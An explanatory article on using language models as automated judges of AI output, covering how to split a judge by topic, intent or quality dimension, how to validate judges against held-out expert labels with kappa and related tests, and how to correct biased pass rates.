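# When one automated judge should become several, and how to decide empirically

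## What an automated judge is and the ways to split one

An automated judge is a language model that grades the output of an AI system. "Judge" here means the model together with its prompt and settings, so one model with two different prompts counts as two judges. Teams that build chatbots, research assistants and coding tools use judges to decide whether a new version is better than the last, and to catch bad answers after release. A team can use one judge for everything a product puts out, or divide the grading among narrower judges that each cover one subject, one kind of request or one aspect of quality.

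An insurer might use an assistant to answer customers' questions about billing, claims and medical cover. The insurer cares about the accuracy, completeness and tone of each answer. A customer asks whether the plan will pay for an MRI scan of the knee. The assistant replies, politely, that the plan covers MRI scans at clinics in its network, that the customer pays the first $500 of each year's medical costs, and that the insurer pays 80% of the rest. All of this agrees with the policy, but the reply leaves out that the insurer must approve the scan beforehand. A customer who relies on the reply may end up with the whole bill.

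The insurer is made up, but the set-up is ordinary. *InsQABench* (2025), which tests question answering about Chinese insurance, uses a model to grade answers about policy clauses for accuracy, completeness and clarity. *OffTopicEval* (2025) includes a sample health-insurance assistant whose reply to a question about an MRI makes no promises and mentions both the network and prior approval.

### What goes in and what comes out

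The judge receives an item, here the customer's question and the assistant's reply, and a rubric, which lists the criteria and scoring levels. One criterion might be whether the reply states every condition the customer must meet before the insurer pays. The judge often also receives a reference answer, a response someone has already established as correct, so that it can compare two texts instead of relying on its own knowledge of insurance. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each agent's result with a reference answer and returned pass or fail with a reason. It agreed with an expert on more than 95% of 100 held-out records. The expert was making the same comparison, so the result shows that the judge could match answers to references but is little evidence that it could assess underwriting without them.

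A judge's simplest output is pass or fail. It can also return a score. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together with a single number from 1 to 10, so a 7 for the MRI reply would not show that a condition was missing. A judge can instead compare two replies to the same question and return a preference. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's survey, recommends preferences for subjective matters such as tone, and direct grading for matters such as faithfulness to a source, where a reply either agrees with the text or doesn't.

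Most judges also write an explanation. A newer class, called decision models, returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two decision models with three ordinary judges from the vendors' cheaper tiers. The ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

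### Why teams use judges, and what a bad one does

Code is the better grader when it can do the job. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) describes code-based checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. It describes human graders as the gold standard, but slow and expensive. Automated judges are useful when code can't grade the answers reliably and human grading would be too slow or expensive. RAND, the research organisation, found that a judge with a single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

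Automated judges' verdicts now have consequences in production. Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, lists three uses: test suites that block a release, monitors that flag problems in a live product, and scores that an automatic optimiser is set to raise.

A faulty judge can distort a release decision. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 1,000 test replies are wrong. The judge catches 60 of them and also fails 5% of the 900 good ones, which is 45. It reports 105 failures, close to the true total, even though it missed 40 wrong replies. Now suppose the team changes the assistant and 150 replies are wrong. The same judge reports about 133 failures. The true failure rate rose by five points, but the reported rate rose by less than three. On a test of a few hundred replies, a team could easily mistake that increase for noise.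 If the judge also favours one version for an irrelevant reason, such as longer replies, it can rank the worse version higher.

Vague criteria do the same kind of damage. Microsoft (2026) warns that if a criterion asks only whether code uses a toolkit "correctly", a judge with partial knowledge of the toolkit will pass broken code. Grading faults of any kind can have a very large effect on scores. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. A researcher then found that the grading rejected correct numbers over rounding, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce. After the team fixed these faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, the model scored 95%.

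Developers have used language models as judges only since early 2023. Before that, they relied on BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), which count the words that an output shares with a human reference and, as *Who judges the judges?* (2026) notes, miss meaning. In one early test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised over 95% of the summaries that were faithful to their source but only 30–60% of the unfaithful ones, though that model has long since been replaced. Developers also trained models specifically for judging, among them Auto-J, JudgeLM and Prometheus, and the first panels of voting models appeared in 2024. The question of how to divide the work is more recent. In June 2025 The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* described a model judge that scored factual accuracy, source quality and tool use. By January 2026 Anthropic was suggesting an isolated judge for each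 dimension.

### Topic, intent and quality dimension

Topic is the subject matter of an item. The MRI reply concerns medical cover, so a split by topic sends it to a medical-cover judge, whose prompt can hold the plan's rules on networks, approvals and exclusions. Specialising is plausibly worthwhile here, because *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) describes coverage rules as hard to apply to particular situations, even for experts. Billing can be far simpler. *Introducing Axlerod* (2026) tested a chatbot for insurance agents on questions such as which bill plan a policy is on, and automated tests compared the replies with known answers, so a separate billing judge for questions like that would waste money.

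User intent is what the customer wants done, in this case to get a fact. If the same customer asked whether to have the scan now or wait until January, or asked for help drafting an appeal against a refused scan, the topic would still be medical cover but the intent would be different. A question about why the premium went up has the same intent as the MRI question but a different topic. Real classifications can mix the two. The scheme for customer enquiries in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) lists premium payments and claim settlement, which are topics, alongside product comparison and product recommendation, which are intents. A team that splits its judges along such a scheme won't know whether separating topics or separating intents helped.

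A quality dimension is one respect in which an answer can be good or bad. An expert would give the MRI reply good marks for accuracy and tone and a bad one for completeness. A split along this axis sends the same reply to three judges, one for each dimension. *INSEva* (2025), another Chinese insurance benchmark, grades faithfulness (consistency with the supplied context) and completeness in separate pipelines. To grade completeness, a model breaks the correct answer into at most 20 statements, and the score is the share that the response covers. If the correct MRI answer consists of four statements (network, first $500, 80%, approval), the assistant's reply covers three and scores 0.75.

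Grading dimensions are hard to keep separate, even when their names are distinct. Under the rubric in *InsQABench*, the grader must mark clarity as bad whenever accuracy and completeness are bad. This rule requires what graders otherwise do by accident, which is to let an overall impression affect separate grades (the halo effect).

The axes also affect the workload differently. A split by topic or intent needs a router, a rule or classifier that sends each item to the right judge, but still grades each reply only once. A split by quality dimension needs no router but grades every reply several times. An insurer that used all three axes, with three values on each, would have 27 judges to maintain. *AI Evals*, a question-and-answer guide by two teachers of a course on evaluation, recommends a separate judge for each type of failure but advises against drawing up a grid of query types before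 looking at how the system fails.

### Four meanings of "several judges"

"Several judges" can mean several calls to one model. Sending the same prompt repeatedly and averaging the scores smooths out the randomness in the model's replies. Lail did this on RewardBench 2, where the judge scores four responses and must give the best one the highest score. Averaging eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, from 71.7%, at five times the cost. Part of the gain probably comes from having fewer ties, which counted as errors. Averaging cut them from 353 to 77 out of 1,753 items. This is still one judge run eight times. Giving each call a different criterion does split the judge, because each call then answers a different question.

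It can mean several prompts on one model, such as a billing prompt and a medical-cover prompt. This is how a team would usually make narrow judges, since a new prompt takes an afternoon to write. (Finding out whether it works takes longer.)

Splitting a judge can mean fine-tuning several models, each for a different part of the grading. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists models trained as judges, including the multilingual M-Prometheus. Most are general judges, so they show that training a judge is feasible, but not whether training one per topic is worthwhile.

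Finally, it can mean using a panel, in which several models vote on the same question about the same item. If models from different companies make different mistakes, a majority vote should cancel many of them. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reported in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of smaller models outperformed one large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. Work from 2026 is much less encouraging because the models' mistakes turn out to coincide.

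The standard measure starts from a list for each judge, with a 1 for every item where its verdict departs from a trusted label and a 0 elsewhere. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' lists. Then n judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0, ten judges count as ten, and with ρ at 1 they count as one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2, and no number of further models with the same correlation could push the figure past 2.6. The best single model tied with the panel on this set and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. Kohli picked the best model on the same items, which flatters it a little, but hardly by 6.5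 points. The 2024 result can stand beside this one, since Verga and colleagues compared their panel with one large model and Kohli compared his with its own best member.

Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models reproduced the spread of human opinion as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 independent human labels per item would, depending on the task. Better models don't help with this problem either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built on small open models were worth about 3.5 independent ones, while three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were worth 1.4. The leading models made fewer errors, but they made them on the same items as one another.

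This matters for decisions because each vote can be mistaken for separate evidence. In one category of test items, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses, one good and one bad, and checked whether the ten judges' votes differed significantly between the good and bad responses. They found a significant difference in 79% of the draws when they counted every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. For grading against rubrics, which is closer to the insurer's case, Rao and Callison-Burch found no condition in which the median verdict clearly beat the most accurate single judge.

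None of this counts against splitting, which divides a judgment into parts instead of repeating it as a panel does. If three models judge whether the MRI reply is complete without being told about the approval rule, they may well all agree that it is. Three narrow judges for accuracy, completeness and tone never vote on the same question, so there is no majority for correlated errors to distort. But they also can't outvote one another's mistakes, so each has to be good enough alone.

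### Cheaper changes that compete with a split

Splitting a judge is worthwhile only if it works better than other fixes for the same fault. In the MRI case, the obvious alternative is to give the judge the missing information. A judge that checks only completeness will still pass the reply if it hasn't been given the approval rule, whereas a general judge with a reference answer that mentions approval has a fair chance of catching the omission. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that a good reference can make verdicts more consistent and reduce a judge's preference for long-winded answers. Somebody has to write the references, though, which is practical for a fixed test set but rarely for live traffic.

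Clarifying a criterion adds almost no expense. For example, "Is the reply complete?" can become "Does the reply name every approval, limit and deadline that applies?" Lail gained 3.0 points by adding one sentence to a generic prompt. For maths items, the sentence told the judge to check the reasoning and the final answer. This was already a very small split by prompt, because the sentence was chosen for each item's category using the benchmark's own labels.

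The team can also switch to a stronger model, though the benefit varies a great deal. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, five small open models averaged 66% accuracy on one set of general preference pairs, and the three leading models averaged 92%. On a safety set, the averages were 65% and 71%. *AI Evals* suggests developing a judge on a powerful model first, then moving to a cheaper one and measuring any loss of accuracy.

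Last, the team can leave the judge unchanged and correct its scores. Judges often have an offset, a tendency to grade higher or lower on average than experts do. On six of seven test sets with graded levels, Rao and Callison-Burch found that every language-model judge they ran graded answers lower than the human raters had. A small labelled sample is enough to estimate the gap. Suppose the insurer's judge passes 90% of 10,000 replies, and on a random 200 of them it passes 91% where experts pass 84%. The judge's pass rate is seven points too high, so the corrected rate is 83%. A formal statistical version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, also gives the margin of error. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the system it grades, no correction can cut the number of expert labels by more than half. The correction also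 fixes only the average, so the MRI reply stays in the log as a pass and the next customer who asks may get the same answer.

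## Measuring a judge against held-out expert labels

Clearer criteria, stronger models and narrower judges are all meant to make a judge agree with experts more often, so a team needs to measure that agreement. The basic method is to have experts grade a sample of real items, run the judge on the same items and compare the grades. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the items, holding some back, and picking a measure that shows the errors the team cares about.

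### Collecting and holding back labels

The team starts with a random sample of real traffic, because invented questions tend to be cleaner than the ones customers ask. A random sample may contain very few bad replies, so the team may want to add some. It should find them through a source such as complaints or appeals, not among replies the judge has already failed. Those leave out every bad reply the judge missed, so using them makes the judge look far better at catching bad replies than it is. The team should also mark the added replies, because agreement on a sample with extra bad replies doesn't measure agreement on live traffic.

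Two or more experts then label every item without seeing each other's labels. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, suggests 30 to 50 items, each labelled pass or fail with a written reason. With a single expert, the judge inherits that person's biases. Two experts can reveal a disagreement, but it takes a third to break the tie. If only one expert is available, the guide recommends that they relabel a random tenth of the items a week later, without seeing their earlier labels, to check whether the two sets agree.

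The guide also suggests that a model could label items first and experts could correct the labels, which is faster. That's reasonable for items the team will use to write the judge, but it's a bad idea for test items. Experts may simply accept a plausible verdict, and the judge then gets credit for agreeing with another model.

The team divides the labelled items into a development set and a held-out test set. It uses the development set to write the prompt, choose examples and compare models. Near-copies of a question should all go into the same set, so that the judge isn't tested on items almost identical to those used to develop it. The team then fixes the model version, prompt and settings, runs the judge on the test set, and compares its labels with the experts'.

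Using the test set repeatedly inflates the result, even if no test item ever appears in a prompt. Suppose the team writes 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tries them all on the same 200 items. Chance typically moves each measured accuracy by about three points, so the best of the 20 will score around 85%. If the team picks that prompt and reports its score, it overstates the prompt's accuracy by about five points. With only 20 test items, the best prompt would score around 95%. The inflation is smaller if the prompts make mostly the same mistakes, as variants of one prompt often do.

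Chrome for Developers advises resampling the labelled items ten times to show that a high score isn't luck. Resampling can show how much the score depends on which items the team happened to draw, but it can't reveal overfitting, because the team tuned the judge on those same items. The guide's last step, a test on 15 to 20 fresh items, can reveal only severe overfitting, since a judge that gets 16 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%. A team that has used its test set to choose between judges should move those items into the development set and label new ones.

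### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing judges that Google set out in October 2026. The team first checks stability by having the judge grade the same output several times. Large swings in the score suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. This check needs no expert time, so it makes sense to do it before paying for labels.

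*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. It adds typos, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's prompt, and compares the judge with people only if its grading barely changes. A stable judge can still be wrong, though. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade student essays at least three times each and found that averaging the repeats made the scores steadier but no more accurate. Lail's gain in accuracy from averaging probably came partly from fewer ties.

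Google's method next compares the judge's labels with those of experts. A lenient judge can look accurate if most test items are good, so Google recommends measures that discount agreement by chance.

Google suggests using a separate evaluator for each criterion, to limit the halo effect, and having at least two different models grade the same output. If the models disagree, the grading may be wrong, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that it is right, since models tend to err on the same items. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

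### Reading a table of 200 items

Suppose the insurer's experts and its judge have each passed or failed 200 held-out replies:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 120 | 25 | 145 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 135 | 65 | 200 |

Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of items on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. Here it is 160 out of 200, or 80%, only 12.5 percentage points above the 67.5% that a judge would score by passing every item.

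Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The judge passes 72.5% of the replies and the experts pass 67.5%. If the verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.725 × 0.675 of the replies and both would fail 0.275 × 0.325 of them, for a chance agreement of 0.57875. The observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.57875) / (1 − 0.57875), or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the judge that passes everything would get, means agreement no better than chance.

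The judge matches the experts on 120 of their 135 passes (89%) and 40 of their 65 fails (62%). Statisticians call these rates sensitivity and specificity when a pass counts as positive. Chrome for Developers counts a fail as positive, so in its terms the 62% is the judge's recall.

If the insurer wants the judge to catch bad replies, the 62% matters most. It means the judge missed 25 of the 65 bad replies. The accuracy figure doesn't show this because there are about twice as many good replies as bad ones, and the judge is much better at recognising good ones. The 62% is also the less certain of the two rates because it is based on only 65 of the 200 items. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 72%.

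Accuracy and kappa also change with the mix of passing and failing replies, even when the judge stays the same. If the experts passed 95% of replies and the judge kept the same two recognition rates, its accuracy would rise to 88% and its kappa would fall to 0.28. A team comparing kappas from two topics with different failure rates could easily conclude that the judge was worse on one topic when it was equally good on both.

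Some judges are far more lenient than this one. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports on 14 models that checked whether feedback was valid. Overall, they recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, had the best rate on invalid feedback (53.5%) and the worst on valid feedback (83.8%).

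A judge can also raise too many false alarms. Precision is the share of replies failed by the judge that the experts also failed, which in the table is 40 out of 55, or 73%. It can be far lower on live traffic if bad replies are rarer there. If only 200 of 10,000 replies are bad, the same judge catches about 123 of them and wrongly fails about 1,089 good ones, so about nine in ten of the replies it fails are good.

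At MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, only 0.6% of the automated judges' flags were correct (Russell, 2026, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*). The team softened the rubrics, chose a model for each judge separately, and raised a flag only when every repeated run returned a fail. Precision rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures. That set can't measure how many milder failures the judges missed under the softer rubrics.

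### Graded scores and offset

When a judge gives grades from 1 to 5, counting exact matches treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts', ignoring direction. The offset keeps the direction, so grades that are too high and too low cancel out. Weighted kappa gives larger errors a larger penalty. In its usual, quadratic form, it is

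κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap if the grades were paired at random)

Suppose experts give four replies the grades 5, 4, 3 and 2. One judge gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 4, 5, 2 and 3. Both have a mean absolute error of 1. The first judge has an offset of −1 and a weighted kappa of 0.71, and adding one point to each of its grades would make them match the experts' exactly. The second has an offset of 0 and a weighted kappa of 0.60, and no constant adjustment can improve it.

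Correlation, which many teams report instead, does not measure the offset between a judge's scores and the experts'. On Brazilian essays, the 12 judges that Sunkavalli tested all correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On English essays, the judges' average scores were spread over 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

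Correcting a judge's offset takes few human grades. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-graded essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. After calibration, the judges still disagreed with humans about particular essays.

### When the experts disagree

A kappa of 0.53 means little without knowing how well the experts agree with one another. If two of the insurer's experts reach 0.55 on the same replies, the judge does about as well as another expert would, but if they reach 0.85, it's well behind. It's fairer to score the judge against each expert in turn than against the majority label. The majority label is usually less erratic than any one expert's, so using it gives the judge an advantage over two experts scored against each other.

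Chrome for Developers tells teams to reach a kappa of at least 0.61 between experts before building the judge. If agreement is lower, the cause is usually the rubric, and the guide advises teams to group the disputed items, read the experts' reasons, add the missing cases to the rubric and label again.

Experts often revise their criteria even when they work alone, because they can't foresee every case. An expert at the insurer might start with "the reply states every condition", then meet a reply that leaves out a condition which can't apply to that customer. Whatever the expert decides, the criterion has changed, and earlier labels may no longer fit it. The expert should settle such questions on the development set and relabel it, then keep the wording fixed for the test set. Otherwise the test labels mix two standards, and some of the errors attributed to the judge are labeling errors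 by the expert.

Some disagreements between experts can't be resolved by rewording the rubric. One expert may think it helpful to tell a customer to put off a scan until January, while another thinks an insurer's assistant should never advise that. If the product needs a single policy, someone with the authority to set it should decide. Otherwise, the team can keep every expert's label and report the judge's results separately for unanimous and disputed items. Rewriting the rubric until kappa passes 0.61 might only replace a hard question with an easier but less useful one.

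### The alternative annotator test

A team that uses the experts' agreement with each other as the benchmark still has to decide how close to it the judge must come. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this with a yes-or-no answer. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person and the judge with everyone else. Suppose experts A, B and C label a reply, and the test leaves out A. If B and C pass the reply, the judge passes it and A fails it, the judge does better on that item. If the judge and A give the same verdict, each counts as at least as good as the other. Over all items, this gives the share on which the judge is at least as good as A, and the share on which A is at least as good as the judge. The judge beats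 A if

(judge's share) > (A's share) − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the fact that people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

They recommend labelling 50 to 100 items. With an allowance of 0.2, the best model for a dataset usually began to pass before 100 items, and in half the cases before 50. With an allowance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150.

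Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced. The results were mixed. With plain instructions, no model passed on summary quality or on comparisons of chatbot conversations, but two passed on summaries when the prompt included four worked examples. When some tasks were broken into separate qualities, the results varied greatly between them. Most models passed on the coherence and relevance of summaries but failed on consistency and fluency. On images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour features but struggled with shape. A team deciding whether to split a judge needs to know about such differences, and it would miss them if it tested only the overall grade.

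The allowance for experts is generous enough that, when failures are rare, a judge can pass the test without catching any. Suppose the experts agree perfectly and fail 10% of replies. A judge that marks every reply as a pass does worse than each expert on only that 10%, which is well within the 20-point allowance, so with 100 items it passes the test. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels. A team looking for rare failures should use that version or check the fail-recognition rate first.

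A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), largely avoids this by no longer requiring the same people to label every item. Each item still needs at least three human labels, but they can come from anyone. The test draws three labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much the replacement changes agreement, corrected for chance. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the results rule out, at the 5% level, an increase in disagreement of 10% or more. About 100 items are often enough.

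Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. In the standard set-up, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs passed. Counting each judge's best prompting technique raised that to 95, though some of the increase may be luck, since they picked the technique on the same items they used for the test. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though the human labelers agreed very closely. On an image dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

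In 49 of the 71 passing cases, agreement went up when the judge replaced a person, because the judge agreed with the remaining people more than that person had. This is in tension with Chrome for Developers' claim that a judge can't be more aligned than the people who built it.

The newer test also has weaknesses. In simulations, judges that gave random labels began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge that followed the majority view passed at high rates even though it ignored a minority who disagreed. If the team knows each expert's group, it can run the test within each group.

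### Correcting a pass rate

The error rates from the test set can also improve the pass rate that a judge reports for thousands of unlabelled replies. Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the rate at which the judge recognises passes, and q₀ the rate at which it recognises fails. The judge passes some good replies and some bad ones, so its observed pass rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

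θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). If the insurer's judge passes 80% of a month's replies, the true pass rate, using the table's error rates, is (0.80 + 0.615 − 1) / (0.889 + 0.615 − 1), or about 82%.

The correction raises the pass rate, even though the judge was too lenient on the test set, because a larger share of the month's replies are good. The judge wrongly fails 11% of good replies and wrongly passes 38% of bad ones, so when 82% of replies are good, the wrong fails outnumber the wrong passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true pass rate at which the two errors balance, which is about 78% for this judge. The judge overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below that point and understates it when the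 true rate is above it.

They also give a formula for the confidence interval. With the table's 200 labels and 10,000 replies for the judge to grade, the interval runs from roughly 73% to 93%, so the move from 80% to 82% is much smaller than the uncertainty. Having the judge grade more replies would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. To use new labels efficiently, Lee and colleagues start with about ten expert passes and ten expert fails, then work out which kind to collect more of. For the insurer, more passes would narrow the interval fastest, though more fails would give a better estimate of how many bad replies the judge catches.

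Prediction-powered inference would instead subtract the judge's five-point offset shown in the table, lowering 80% to 75%, which is seven points below the other estimate. This method assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the month's replies. They almost certainly aren't, because the judge passed only 72.5% of them, compared with 80% of the month's replies. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled items differ from the traffic, while the 1978 formula stays correct.

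When the sample is random, prediction-powered inference is often the more precise of the two. With 200 labels from the same traffic, its margin of error would be about plus or minus six points. That is only slightly better than using the experts' labels alone, because a judge that is wrong on one item in five adds little information. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that the method also doesn't help when a trusted rater has already graded every item.

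That study also shows that the 1978 correction is imprecise when the labelled set is too small. An automatic scorer put the difference between two experimental conditions at 11.3 points, and the study's main rater put it at 7.0. With only 48 labelled items per condition, the correction changed the scorer's figure to 3.2, which was nearly as far off in the other direction. More labelled data can give better results. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a method that models each judge's two error rates from five labelled datasets. The method cut the largest error to 1.2%, less than half that of the best vote among 14 models.

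### Why the correction fails across slices

The 1978 formula still works when the share of bad replies changes, but only if the judge recognises them as well as before. This is often not the case when a team applies one pair of error rates to different topics.

Suppose half of the 200 replies are about billing and half about medical cover. Of the 25 bad billing replies the judge catches 23, and of the 40 bad medical ones it catches only 17. It recognises 70 of the 75 good billing replies and 50 of the 60 good medical ones. These figures add up to the same table as before. Applying the pooled error rates, 89% and 62%, to each topic gives:

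| | Experts' pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Pass rate after pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 75% | 72% | 67% |
| Medical cover | 60% | 73% | 68% |
| All replies | 67.5% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The overall figure is exactly right, but the figures for both topics are badly wrong. According to the corrected rates, medical cover is slightly better than billing, when it's actually 15 points worse, so the insurer would send its engineers to the wrong topic.

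Separate error rates for each topic would fix this, but each topic's pair of rates needs its own labels. With 40 bad medical replies, the judge's measured catch rate of 43% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 58%. The gap between 92% and 43% is still hard to attribute to chance, so medical cover is a candidate for a better prompt or its own judge. Testing whether a new judge does better than the old one requires a separate comparison of the two on the same items.

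*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found the same fault in real data. It estimated judges' error rates on a full benchmark and used them to correct accuracy figures, mostly for subsets easier than the whole benchmark. Of the 35 corrected figures, 30 were above 100%, and for 28 of those the entire confidence interval was above 100%. The insurer's pooled rates would also give a corrected figure above 100% on any topic where the judge passed more than 89% of replies. A team would notice an impossible figure, but would see nothing wrong with 67% and 68%.

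## Splitting by quality dimension: one criterion per call or all at once

A new judge for medical cover would probably differ from the old general judge in its prompt, its examples and the items it grades, so it would be hard to tell which change helped. A split by quality dimension is easier to study because the team can keep the model, the items and the wording of every criterion the same, and change only how many criteria the judge sees at once. Whole-rubric judging uses a single call to return separate verdicts on the MRI reply's accuracy, completeness and tone, while per-criterion judging uses three calls that return one verdict each. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes separate calls as a common set-up for grading open-ended answers.

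### Arguments for and against separate calls

The main argument for separate calls is the halo effect, which psychologists have documented in human graders since 1920. In a language model, the order of writing adds to the problem because each part of a reply depends on the text before it. If the model grades accuracy and completeness first, those grades can influence its grade for tone.

An early test suggests that this effect can be very strong. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries on four qualities in one reply. GPT-4's scores for one pair of qualities correlated at 0.979, while human scores for the same pair correlated at 0.315. The second score therefore added almost nothing to the first. GPT-4's coherence scores also agreed less with expert scores when coherence came later in the reply. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a team that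 grades everything in one call could still put the most important criterion first.

Separate calls only help if each prompt leaves out the other grades. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gives a judge a random score, always below the pass mark, presented as the result of an earlier round of grading. Because the score holds no information about the answer, an independent judge would give the same average grade with or without it. The study concludes that seeing earlier scores compromises a judge's independence. If the insurer passes the completeness grade on to its tone judge, it may bring back the halo effect that separate calls were meant to remove.

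One argument against separate calls is that each judge can't see the other criteria. A judge that sees only "Is the reply accurate?" has to decide for itself whether leaving out the approval rule counts as an inaccuracy. If it also sees a criterion for completeness, it can tell which criterion the omission falls under. Separate calls may therefore count the same fault twice. They also cost more, since each one repeats the instructions and the whole item.

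### Accuracy with the same criteria

Rao and Callison-Burch compared grading one criterion per call with grading all criteria at once, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges. They took 1,021 items from seven benchmarks with human grades and arranged them in nine panels: chemistry answers, chatbots' health advice, learners' essays, general assistant replies, long answers to everyday questions, and four sets of dialogue. Each judge graded all 5,003 item-criterion pairs in both modes, with the same wording and the same order of answer options.

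Three judges on nine panels give 27 comparisons. Rao and Callison-Burch called two modes different if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy excluded zero. They called them at parity if the 90% interval lay entirely within five points of zero, a margin they chose after the fact. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 were at parity, 7 were inconclusive and 4 showed a difference.

Two of the four differences favoured whole-rubric judging, which gained Luna 5.9 points and Gemini 6.1, both on learners' essays. The other two favoured separate calls. With whole-rubric judging, Luna lost 5.3 points on the long answers and Gemini lost 4.5 on the assistant replies. After correction for 27 comparisons, only the essay gains remained significant in the main test, though Luna's loss was also significant in a second test.

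The whole rubric may have improved essay grading more by making Luna less harsh than by giving it context. With separate calls, Luna graded essays 1.28 levels below the human raters on average and matched their exact level only 14.1% of the time. With the whole rubric, it was 1.05 levels too low. A team could probably have got some of the same improvement by raising the separate-call scores by a fixed amount. Although average accuracy rose, not every criterion improved. Luna's accuracy on syntax rose from 13.2% to 30.6%, but its accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%.

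Across all nine panels, whole-rubric judging raised accuracy by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. But essays make up almost a third of the pairs, and without them the changes were −0.5, −0.7 and +1.2 points, none clearly different from zero. So neither mode is generally more accurate for short items like the remaining ones.

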